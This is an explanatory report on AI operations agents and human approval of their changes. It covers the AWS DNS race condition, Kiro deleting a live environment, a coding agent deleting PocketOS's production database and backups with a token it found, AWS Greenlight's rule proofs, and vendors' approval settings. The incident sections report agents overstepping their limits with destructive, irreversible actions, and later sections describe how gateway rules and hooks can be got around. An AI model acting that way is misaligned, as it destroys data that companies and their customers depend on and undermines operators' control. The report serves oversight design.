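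Before an Enactor started on a plan, it checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It made this check only once, which was normally enough because Enactors finished quickly. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow and had to keep retrying its updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor picked up one of them. The table shows what happened next, using invented plan numbers.

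| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts | Has not started | 99 |
| 2 | Retries its updates to other endpoints | Applies plan 130 to every endpoint | 130 |
| 3 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | Starts cleaning up old plans | 100 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

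At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the main DynamoDB endpoint had no addresses left, so programs could not open new connections through it.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when several programs happen to act in a particular order. An old plan could overwrite a newer one whenever

time of the check < time of the newer update < time of the delayed update

The longer an Enactor took between its check and its update, the more likely another update was to happen in between. Overwriting plan 130 might have done little harm by itself, since most of the load balancers in plan 100 were probably still working. But the clean-up then emptied the outdated list of addresses.

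Later articles about AI and outages at Amazon often mention the October outage too, so PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* clarifies that AI coding tools did not cause it.

### Why the automation could not repair itself

The next plan should have restored the addresses, but deleting the plan in force had left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying another plan. AWS doesn't explain the inconsistency in detail. One plausible reason is that an Enactor updates an endpoint by replacing its current plan, and there was no longer a current plan to replace. Having three Enactors didn't help because all three depended on the same damaged data.

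Engineers started investigating at once and took 50 minutes to trace the fault to DynamoDB's DNS records. Some of their own tools also relied on DynamoDB, so they had to repair those before going further. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded stored copies of the empty record.

The same fault would have hampered an approval system. Until 1:25 AM, many customers could not sign in to the AWS console with ordinary user accounts. The service that issues temporary credentials was returning errors until 1:19 AM, and AWS's Ops Agent now needs temporary credentials for every approved change. An operator could have been unable to sign in to approve a repair, or the agent might have received the approval but not the credentials. A company that requires approval therefore needs a way to approve and make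 changes that doesn't depend on the region it may have to repair.

### Twelve more hours of repairs

Restoring DynamoDB's address did not end the outage. Over the next twelve hours, engineers had to intervene by hand in several other services.

| Time on 20 October | Problem | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| By 1:15 AM | Internal services and tools could not reach DynamoDB | Applied temporary fixes for some of them |
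| By 2:25 AM | The main endpoint had no addresses | Restored the DNS information |
| 4:14 AM | The software that manages AWS's rental servers was overloaded | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines |
| 6:45 AM | Automatic repairs were blocking data-analysis systems | Stopped the queue of repairs from growing |
| 9:36 AM | Health checks were removing working capacity | Switched off automatic failover |
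| 11:23 AM | The earlier limits were still rejecting requests | Began to relax them |
| 2:09 PM | New servers were working normally again | Switched automatic failover back on |

The overload at 4:14 AM occurred in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and has to confirm it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Customers' existing servers kept running during the fault, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, so the software stayed busy but made no progress.

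AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers tried several remedies before one worked, which was to restart selected machines and so empty their queues. By 5:28 AM the software had renewed every lease. By then the outage was also creating a backlog of network settings for new servers, many of which started without a working connection.

That backlog also disrupted AWS's network load balancers, which use health checks to automatically take machines that don't respond out of service. New servers failed the checks because their settings had not arrived, so the software repeatedly removed healthy capacity and returned it when a later check succeeded. The extra load slowed the checks and set off an automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. Connection errors stopped after the engineers switched the failover off.

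Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had a similar problem. Its automation replaces a server when the server's credentials expire. During the outage, credentials expired on many servers, but EC2 couldn't supply replacements, so the affected systems were stuck partway through a repair. AWS's operators finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first fault.

Replacing a broken server is a routine repair that a team might well approve in advance, but it works only if a new server is available. A standing approval for replacements should therefore include that condition and limit how many servers the automation may replace at once.

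An operations agent might have found the DNS fault in under 50 minutes, since a missing address leaves clear evidence. The EC2 overload would have been harder because it continued after its trigger had gone. Agents did much worse on SREGym's unfamiliar problems, which include faults of this kind.

### What AWS switched off, and why approval would not have helped

AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide after the outage. It promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before switching the two systems on again. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, more tests of EC2's recovery, and better control of incoming work when queues grow long. None of these measures requires a person to approve routine changes.

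The number of DNS changes would make such approval impractical, as it did for Google's Autopilot, but approval would also have been the wrong kind of check. A person asked to approve plan 100 at the start would have seen that it was newer than the plan in force and would have been right to approve it, because it became dangerous only later. If the Enactor had checked the plan and then waited ten minutes for a person to approve it, it could have overwritten any newer plan applied in that time.

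Operations agents can run into the same problem. Suppose the web shop's agent asks at 14:14 for permission to return the checkout service to its previous version. Before the operator sees the request, a developer releases a corrected version at 14:20. The operator approves the rollback at 14:25, but the previous version is now the one with the leak. To prevent this, the request should name the exact version to restore, and the agent should check after approval that the faulty version is still running.

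A person might not have stopped the clean-up either, because a request to delete a plan thirty generations old looks harmless unless it shows that the plan is in use. A rule against deleting a plan in use would have caught the mistake every time. Checking the plan's age again just before each update would also have caught it, as long as no other Enactor could change the endpoint between the check and the update.

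Auditing the outcome would have revealed the fault quickly but would not have prevented it. An automatic rollback that relied on the Enactors would also have failed, because they could no longer apply any plan, including an old one.

### Kiro deletes an environment

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a much smaller failure at AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption to the system, which lets customers explore their AWS spending, lasted 13 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* also gives only mid-December as the date.

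Recreating an environment is an ordinary way to fix a system in the cloud. If infrastructure-as-code files describe all the servers and settings, a tool can delete everything and rebuild it, which may be quicker than finding the faulty setting. This is often reasonable for a test system that nobody is using, but a live service stays unavailable until the rebuild finishes, and any data that exists only in the old environment is lost. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon said what Kiro was trying to fix or why the recovery took so long.

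Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It confirmed that the interruption had affected AWS Cost Explorer, but said that only one of its 39 regions was affected and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The Decoder identifies the region as one of two in mainland China. The incident was minor compared with the October outage.

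### Two explanations that fit together

GeekWire points out that the original article already included Amazon's main defence. It also notes that Amazon sells such agents to customers, so a story about an outage caused by AI is particularly unwelcome. The newspaper's sources had their own concerns. Some employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, and Amazon was closely tracking whether 80% of its developers used them every week.

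The two accounts agree on more than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that AI tools were involved, though by "coincidence", and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its published reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not address its reported 13-hour length or the decision to delete the environment.

Misconfigured permissions explain why the deletion was possible. They don't explain why Kiro chose it. An outage of this kind requires both:

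chance of an outage = chance of choosing a harmful deletion × chance that nothing stops it

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but how often this would happen also depends on how often the person or agent chooses a harmful deletion. As an invented example, suppose an agent chooses one once in 1,000 tasks and an engineer once in 10,000, and that correct permissions stop 99% of these deletions.

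| Who makes the change | Outages with correct permissions | Outages with permissions that stop nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Engineer | 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |

With these numbers, the permissions would matter more than whether an agent or an engineer did the work, and Amazon would be right to fix them first. But the agent would still cause ten times as many outages as the engineer. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish error rates for agents or engineers, so nobody outside the company can check this claim.

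Amazon's statement about Kiro's default settings also leaves open the main question of whether anyone approved the deletion. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". Either someone had turned the requests off or someone had approved the deletion. The second would show that requiring approval doesn't always prevent a harmful action.

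The evidence for the newspaper's claim of a second outage is much weaker than the evidence for the Kiro incident. Three employees said that Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon initially told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day later, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent only if something did happen but Amazon doesn't count it as affecting AWS, perhaps because it involved an internal system.

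### Whether approval would have stopped Kiro

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. Changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not require this in either incident. Requiring a colleague to approve each action would probably have prevented the December outage. Deleting a live environment is rare and drastic, and a colleague who read the request would have had good reason to ask for a smaller repair.

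The engineer who gave Kiro the task would have been a less reliable approver because that person already wanted the problem fixed, had seen the agent's reasoning, and might have been approving requests all afternoon. Either approver could also have missed the deletion if it was one line in a long plan, or if the request did not make clear that the environment was live.

Permissions that did not allow deletion would have prevented the Kiro deletion even if nobody was paying attention. The ban on deletion in AWS's Ops Agent does not apply to Kiro.

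### Peer review and a disputed sign-off rule

After the December incident, AWS introduced safeguards including staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must review each change to a live system, or only that a colleague must approve an engineer's access to one. Under the second reading, an agent could still delete an environment once the engineer had access. Amazon gave no end date for the requirement.

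Last Week in AWS, a publication critical of the company, objected that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, though not all were in engineering. The objection is reasonable, because reviewers with too many requests have less time for each one.

A second dispute, about Amazon's shop rather than AWS, followed in March 2026, after the shop's website and app were down for almost six hours that month. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, for a meeting about this and other incidents. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to approve any AI-assisted changes. The reported rule covered only the retail business.

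Amazon denied that the rule existed. The company told Rogelberg (*Proceed with caution*, 2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need such a sign-off. It then published a statement saying that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

Amazon probably did tighten some controls. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary safety practices for critical systems. These measures could have applied whether or not AI was involved, which would fit Amazon's denial. Roytburg also reports that someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document before the meeting, so Amazon may also have drafted the sign-off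 rule and then dropped or softened it.

It is therefore unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. There is no good reason to assume it still applies in December 2026, because the 90-day reset would have ended around June unless Amazon extended it.

Amazon's account of the one retail incident that involved AI also gives reason to doubt how much a sign-off would help. An AI tool gave inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer decided to follow it. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by checking the advice independently. Amazon blamed its systems for letting the error spread further than it should have. Limiting how far such an error can spread would reduce the harm whether or not a reviewer spotted it.

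By October, Amazon was putting more emphasis on results, at least in how it assesses its engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) shared a memo telling engineers that their work is best measured by long-term outcomes. The memo also warns that outcomes can take time to appear and are hard to measure and to separate from other trends. It is not a policy on approving changes to live systems, but anyone who audits an agent's repairs will face the same difficulties.

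### PocketOS and the value of delayed deletion

A deletion at a small company in April 2026 resembles the Kiro incident. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database. A single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, also removed the backups on the same storage volume. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging.

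According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume. It used an access token it had found, and the company had not realised the token allowed deletions. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own explanation.

In both incidents, an agent reportedly responded to a problem by deleting something, and its credentials allowed the deletion. Two incidents can't show how often agents do this, but they suggest that a team should not rely on an agent to recognise when a deletion is out of proportion to the problem.

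Per-action approval might have saved the database, but only if the approval request had shown that the volume held live data. An operator who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved deleting what looked like a staging volume. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion even if no one had noticed the mistake.

Auditing outcomes could not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports a resulting outage of 30 hours. But Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway, the provider, later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases.

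With a delay like that, an audit can reverse a deletion if someone notices it in time:

time until someone notices < time until the provider erases the data

Forty-eight hours is plenty of time to recover a deleted live database, because someone usually notices within minutes that it is missing, but it can be too short for an archive that staff open once a month. If an agent deletes the archive at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody reviews the agent's work until Monday morning, the provider will have erased the data on Sunday evening.

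## AWS Greenlight: proved rules in place of human review

AWS Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview on 1 December 2026, tries to block an agent's mistakes before they happen, without asking anyone, whereas a delay on deletion gives people time to reverse them. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that most companies have people review an agent's critical decisions, and many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation because the agents are constantly waiting for humans. Greenlight addresses this complaint by having people approve rules instead, and AWS uses mathematical logic to show that the agent cannot break them.

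### What Greenlight checks, and when

Greenlight starts by denying an agent access to every tool and network destination. The team then decides which connections to allow (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as security standards, runbooks (written procedures for known problems) and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the rule would have blocked.

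Once the rules are in force, Greenlight checks each tool call, such as a request to restart a server, before it runs. The check runs outside the agent, so the agent can't change or bypass the rules. It runs either in AgentCore Gateway, AWS's connection point between agents and tools, or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. The proof is completed before deployment, and at each call Greenlight only enforces the approved rules.

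AWS says the gateway intercepts all agent traffic that passes through it. Greenlight could therefore govern AWS Ops Agent only if that agent's changes took this route, and neither Pogorelec nor Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026) mentions Ops Agent. AWS limits Ops Agent differently, with a session policy for each approved operation. Until AWS says otherwise, customers should assume that Greenlight covers only agents they build or run themselves.

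Developers can use Greenlight from Kiro, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex by typing "govern my agent". The rules written this way don't necessarily apply to the coding agent that helped write them, so a company that wants to prevent another Kiro deletion should confirm that Kiro's own commands pass through the gateway or the sandbox.

### How a solver finds a gap

Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules, facts and assumptions. AWS has used it for more than a decade, for example to check whether any combination of settings leaves a storage bucket open to the internet. A proof covers every combination, including those that tests don't try.

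To check an agent's permissions, software translates them into a logical statement about possible actions, and does the same with the rule the agent must obey. A program called a solver then looks for an action that makes both parts of this statement true:

the permissions allow the action AND the action breaks the rule

If the solver shows that no such action can exist, that result is the proof. AWS's *Prove It, Part 1* contrasts this with statistics: "There is no confidence interval." If such an action can exist, the solver produces an example, called a counterexample. The solver may also fail to settle the question, which leaves the team without a proof.

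Suppose the web shop's operators want this rule: no agent may change a production database outside the maintenance window, which runs from 02:00 to 04:00 on Sundays. In this invented example, they give the agent two permissions:

1. It may change a database labelled "test" at any time, and one labelled "production" only during the window.
2. It may edit labels at any time.

The solver first checks one change at a time. A change could break the rule only by affecting a production database outside the window, but the first permission allows such changes only inside it, so no single change can break the rule. To check the same thing for one database, a tester would have to try all 10,080 minutes of the week.

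The solver then considers sequences of calls and finds this one:

| Time | Call | Why the permissions allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:00 | Change the label of the orders database from "production" to "test" | The agent may edit labels at any time |
| Tuesday, 14:01 | Change the layout of the orders database | The label now reads "test" |

Two harmless-looking permissions together let the agent change the live database on a busy afternoon. An agent asked to tidy up labels could make the first call by mistake, without trying to get around the rule. The operators could withdraw the second permission, or forbid changes to any database whose label has changed during the same task.

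This kind of search sets Greenlight apart from earlier products. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, points out that AWS and Microsoft already sold or gave away tools that enforce rules outside the agent. Greenlight adds a search through the possible orders of tool calls, rules that depend on earlier events in a task, and warnings about permissions that become dangerous in combination. Dickson calls checking the rules before they reach the agent real progress.

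### The case against testing and human review

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued at re:Invent that small error rates add up. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes his example of an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps and takes 1,000 steps. If errors are independent, then

chance of no errors = (1 − error rate)^steps

This gives 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, close to the 35% Garman cited. Repairing an incident usually takes far fewer steps. SREGym's agents usually took fewer than 30 before their first change. At Garman's error rate, an agent would complete 30 steps without an error 97% of the time.

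Greenlight also stops only errors that break a rule. If the rules caught half of the errors in Garman's example, the chance that no error gets through would rise from 37% to about 61%. Even when a rule stops an error, the blocked step might leave the job unfinished.

The argument against testing is stronger, because an agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences, without counting differences in server or time of day. People will test only the sequences they think of, and they probably wouldn't think of the relabelled database. In *Prove It, Part 2*, a post on AWS's site for startups, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) also argue that automated reasoning costs a fraction of what manual checking does. That is plausible for rules that apply to thousands of calls, though a small team with five incidents a month might spend longer agreeing on the rules than approving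 the repairs.

Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, told CBINEWS that people who approve every action eventually miss something. A checkpoint isn't subject to fatigue, and it also blocks a forbidden call when the agent is following a misleading instruction that someone planted in a log or ticket.

### What "100 percent enforcement" covers

Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, told Millward that Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent". This is believable for a narrow task, because a tool call is a structured request with a name, fields and values, which a conventional program can compare with a rule without interpreting prose.

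AWS makes a weaker claim for a related product that has to interpret prose. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) gives an accuracy of "up to 99%" for detecting correct answers from language models. Greenlight doesn't interpret prose when it checks a call, but a language model still has to turn the company's documents into rules beforehand. If the model translates a runbook incorrectly and nobody notices, Greenlight will enforce the incorrect rule every time. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) notes that the older product's results similarly depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

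AWS has also proved that the policy language its gateway uses is correct, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. The proof guards against errors in how the language works, but not against a customer writing the wrong rule.

The maintenance-window rule could fail in ways that a proof wouldn't reveal. Someone may have labelled a live database "prod", and AWS's documentation, as Dickson summarises it, warns that a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. Or the agent might start an hour-long change at 03:55. If the rule checks only the time of the call, the gateway allows the change, even though the operators meant the work to be finished by 04:00.

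The proof also can't catch an identity check that wrongly returns "verified", or a tool that does something other than what its description promises. Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, describes Project Code Confidence, a separate AWS project that tries to prove that code behaves as intended and, where it finds a possible flaw, writes a test to confirm it. A company could use it to check the tools behind the gateway, although AWS has so far opened it only to selected applicants.

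Finally, the rules only apply to actions that pass through the gateway. According to AWS's documentation, its permissions analysis covers the gateway a customer names but doesn't rule out access to others. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found. If an agent with such a token can contact the cloud provider directly, a rule at the gateway won't stop it. Running the agent in a sandbox that blocks unapproved destinations should prevent this.

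### A permitted restart of the wrong service

Even a well-written rule, enforced every time, can allow a bad decision. Suppose the shop's operators let their agent restart the checkout, search or catalogue service, each at most once an hour. The solver proves that no sequence of calls can exceed that limit or touch the databases. When checkout slows down at 14:10, the agent wrongly identifies the search service as the cause and restarts it. Search is unavailable for a minute, orders are still waiting for database connections, and the real repair starts late.

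Greenlight would not block this restart, because search is on the list and nobody has restarted it in the past hour. An operator asked to approve it might have noticed that the traces show orders waiting for the database and nothing wrong with search.

The operators can't fix this with a rule that allows restarting only the service that caused the problem, because finding that service is the agent's job and the gateway doesn't have that information. They could require an active alert on the service before a restart. That would prevent some mistakes, but a fault in one service often sets off alerts in others.

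The Incident-Arena benchmark gives a rough idea of how much such rules could help. About 23% of the failed attempts involved forbidden changes to settings, which a gateway with the right rules could have blocked. Most of the other failures were incomplete or temporary repairs made within the agent's limits, and Greenlight would have let them through. Blocking the forbidden changes would still have been worthwhile, because nobody expects changes outside the task.

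### Approving rules instead of actions

An operator who uses Greenlight gives standing approval, but with better information than usual. The operator has time to read the proposed rule, look at a counterexample and see which of last month's calls the rule would have blocked. A person woken at 3:47 AM to approve a restart has no time for such checks. But a mistaken rule can do harm every time the same situation arises, while a mistaken approval of one restart does harm once. Kephart and Chess had the same worry about badly stated goals in 2003.

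Bellamkonda notes that the security, legal and finance departments may also want a say in the rules, and that their wishes have to be precise enough for software to enforce. Software can enforce "refund at most $200" or, in operations, "no more than one restart an hour", but a person still has to decide how to "use good judgement with an upset customer" or whether a restart will help.

After deployment, the team can give Greenlight records of what the agent has done, and it will propose new or revised rules. People have to approve these too, as Lagonsin (2026) also reports in *Amazon Web Services launches Greenlight for AI agents*. This could reveal exceptions that nobody wrote down, but it could also turn bad habits into policy. If the agent has restarted a leaking service every week, weekly restarts will look normal in the records. The person who approves the rule needs to ask why the restarts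 were necessary.

There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works in practice. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage software company LoanLogics have described only what they plan to do with Greenlight. Datadog is connecting Greenlight to its AI Gateway, for instance to cap what customers spend on models, which has little to do with repairing systems. The investment bank Morgan Stanley has only forecast that Greenlight could reduce errors in long tasks.

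Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a logging mode first, recording what the rules would have blocked without blocking it. Each rule should have a named owner, as firewall rules do, and the team should check every assumption attached to a "verified" result. For actions that can't be undone, Dickson would keep a person involved until the team has good reason to trust the rules. For example, a team could let the agent restart the checkout service under a proved rule but require it to ask before changing the layout of the orders database.

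The wait that Greenlight is supposed to end will also return whenever an agent needs to do something the rules don't allow. If a repair is blocked at 3:47 AM, the service stays just as slow as it would if an approval request went unanswered, and someone still has to get up. AWS expects this to happen less often as the rules improve. The operator who was woken will be tempted to widen the rule the next morning, but should run the solver again first.

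## Which decisions vendors keep for humans

With Greenlight, a company decides which of an agent's actions need a person. Vendors of ready-made operations agents make some of these decisions for their customers, and they disagree. For example, AWS and Microsoft don't let their agents delete resources, even with approval, while Pulumi's agent can delete them without asking if the user has chosen Auto mode.

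### Eight decisions in five products

The table assumes that the customer has allowed the agent to make changes and given it the permissions it needs. "Free" means the agent acts without asking, "per action" and "standing" are the two kinds of approval, and "either" means the customer can choose between them. A dagger marks an inference from a vendor's general rules rather than a documented case.

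| Decision | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Google's Gemini Cloud Assist | Datadog's Bits AI | Pulumi Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry and settings | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Restart or scale a service | Per action† | Either | Per action | Either | Either† |
| Change network settings | Per action for a route, refused for a firewall rule | Either† | Per action† | Unclear | Either† |
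| Delete resources | Refused | Refused | Per action† | Unclear | Either† |
| Change identities and permissions | Refused with the ready-made role | Either | Per action† | Unclear | Either† |
| Read credentials | Standing, for decryption | Refused for Key Vault | Unclear | Unclear | Free |
| Commit money for a long term | Unclear | Either† | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Change its own limits | Refused | Either† | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

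The table omits Resolve AI's agent and AWS's FinOps Agent because, when their makers last described them, they could read data but make none of these changes. It also omits Edge Delta, which sets its levels for broad areas of work that don't match the table's rows.

The vendors differ most on credentials. According to AWS, Ops Agent never needs approval to read, and since 5 August customers can also give it permission to decrypt data. Granting that permission is a standing approval, and the decrypted data could include passwords, depending on what the agent's role can access. Microsoft blocks its agent from running any Key Vault command, but companies also keep credentials elsewhere. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent finds an invalid storage connection string in a program and corrects it after approval. These strings usually contain an access key.

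Neither AWS nor Microsoft lists long-term purchases among the actions its agent is barred from taking. AWS's ready-made role excludes nine groups of operations, but not capacity purchases, so whether Ops Agent could propose a three-year commitment depends on AWS's list of supported operations. Microsoft's agent isn't limited by such a list. The rules may omit purchases because these agents began as tools for handling incidents, which don't involve buying Savings Plans. However, on 2 December AWS documented a preview of a FinOps specialist inside Ops Agent, which gives its customers a reason to ask whether the agent can propose such commitments.

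### Why vendors refuse some actions

The most obvious reason to keep an action for a person is that it can't be undone. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, advice for companies that build their own agents, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It carries out medium-risk actions but notifies the operator. It waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible actions.

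Irreversibility explains well why AWS and Microsoft both refuse deletion, but it explains other decisions poorly. Neither company rules out long-term purchases, which nobody can undo after the first few days. AWS's ready-made role excludes role assignments, even though an operator can withdraw a mistaken one within a minute. Pulumi allows deletion because a tool that builds infrastructure from files couldn't replace or remove anything without it.

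Blast radius explains even less of the table. Microsoft, Google and Pulumi treat changing a route and restarting a service alike, although a wrong route can cut off every program on a network and restarting one service usually affects far fewer users. Vendors mostly limit blast radius through the agent's permissions. Microsoft recommends starting with access to a single resource and widening it to a group of resources for production. This is sensible because the same command can be trivial on a test server and disastrous on the server that takes payments, a difference that a list of permitted commands can't capture.

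The risk that an agent will expand its own powers explains more of AWS's column. AWS cites this risk as its reason for not letting its agent change permissions boundaries or pass roles to services. The risk could also explain Microsoft's block on Key Vault, because a password or key gives its holder power, as the token did in the PocketOS deletion. But if vendors applied this reasoning consistently, Microsoft would also refuse role assignments, and Pulumi would make Neo ask before opening a store of credentials.

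Liability is a weaker explanation. Takayama reports that AWS wants operators to delete resources with their own credentials, which puts a named person behind each deletion. But AWS's documentation already makes customers responsible for most of what can go wrong, so AWS has little legal need to refuse anything. The broadest statement of customer responsibility is for FinOps Agent, which can only write tickets and messages. Reputation probably matters more. A customer whose database vanished would blame the vendor regardless of the terms, and Amazon spent days defending itself after Kiro deleted one environment.

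### Permissions: excluded on AWS, allowed on Azure

AWS leaves identity management out of its ready-made role, while Microsoft lets its agent assign roles. Two of Schmidt's tests show the drawback of each choice. In one, a program lacked permission to write to its database table. AWS's role would have blocked the right repair, but an agent with Azure's rules could have made it. In the other, the table name was wrong, but the agent blamed a permission. AWS's role would have blocked the bad repair, whereas on Azure only the approver could have stopped it, and in Autonomous mode nobody could have.

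Missing permissions are a common cause of failures, so Microsoft's agent should be able to finish more repairs. But some of those repairs will leave behind unneeded access that nobody notices, because a program runs just as well with too many permissions as with the right number.

AWS's exclusion also doesn't cover every change to access. The role omits the services that manage identities, but some AWS resources have their own access rules. For example, a storage bucket's policy can let an outside account read the bucket's files. That policy belongs to the storage service, which the role allows in full, so only the list of supported operations can prevent such a change from appearing on the operator's screen. A customer can also replace the ready-made role with a broader one.

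On Azure, a customer gets much the same result by never granting the agent the right to assign roles. The protection disappears if an administrator makes the agent an Owner to complete a difficult repair, or lets it use an administrator's credentials for one command.

### Fixed limits, defaults and advice

A vendor can build in a limit that customers cannot remove, set a default limit that they can change, or only recommend one. The difference matters to buyers because a product demonstration looks the same in all three cases.

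| Control | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not delete resources | Fixed | Fixed |
| A person approves each change in production | Fixed | Advice |
| The agent cannot change anything at first | Default | Default |
| The agent cannot assign roles | Default | Default |
| The agent's role covers only what it needs | Advice | Advice |

Only three of the ten entries are fixed, and two of those are refusals that apply whether or not a person is involved. The third is AWS's requirement that a person approve every change. This is unusual among these products, though Resolve AI also requires approval every time, and Google does for changes that a user requests in its chat panel. Customers of Microsoft, Edge Delta and Pulumi can remove the approval step by changing a setting, and Datadog customers can do so in a preview. For most of these products, then, whether a person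 decides depends on what the customer has configured and whether the customer follows the vendor's advice.

Vendors can change even a fixed limit in their next release. In about eight months, AWS went from advising read-only permissions to offering a role that allows nearly everything, and Microsoft soon dropped its agent-wide upper limit on autonomy. A company that relies on a vendor to block an action should therefore also withhold the permission for that action, because the vendor can't change that setting.

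Some settings are easier to loosen than to tighten. On Azure, administrators can write rules that allow a tool, deny it or make the agent ask first, but people who build custom agents can only add rules that allow tools, according to Microsoft. Hooks are checks that can still force a pause in Autonomous mode. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* explains that hooks on the main agent can check whether it may start a child agent, but the child does not inherit them. A team that uses a hook to make the agent ask before assigning roles should test whether a child agent can assign one without asking.

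Microsoft's SRE Agent also departs from the company's own advice. Microsoft's general guidance on agents for software delivery gives three examples of work that an agent may do unattended, none of which changes a running system: sorting bug reports, running read-only queries and writing unit tests. Under the same guidance, infrastructure changes need approval even in a non-production environment. But the SRE Agent documentation recommends Autonomous mode for incidents in test systems and lists it as the default for every new response plan.

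AWS is more cautious with Ops Agent than its own oversight guidance recommends. It advises against treating every action alike, because this slows down routine work and can let a dangerous decision through among harmless ones. Ops Agent requires approval for every change it supports, so it has neither of the lighter tiers that AWS recommends. That is defensible for a feature released in late August. Customers need some record of which changes went well before they can sort them into tiers, and a wrong approval rule at AWS would affect all its customers at once.

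The same guidance recommends a time limit on approval requests. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the agent should fall back to a safe default. During an outage, there may be no safe default. If the web shop's agent asks to roll back the checkout service and nobody replies, doing nothing loses orders, while rolling back anyway defeats the purpose of requiring approval. A second reviewer is the better choice in that case, so a company that requires approval at night needs two people on call.

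### Audits and financial rules

Some companies can't switch off approval, even where the product allows it. Financial and security auditors commonly look for evidence that nobody can change a live system alone. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires segregation of duties at European banks and insurers. It also leaves financial firms fully responsible for their obligations when they buy technology services, so a bank can't hand responsibility for segregation to its cloud provider.

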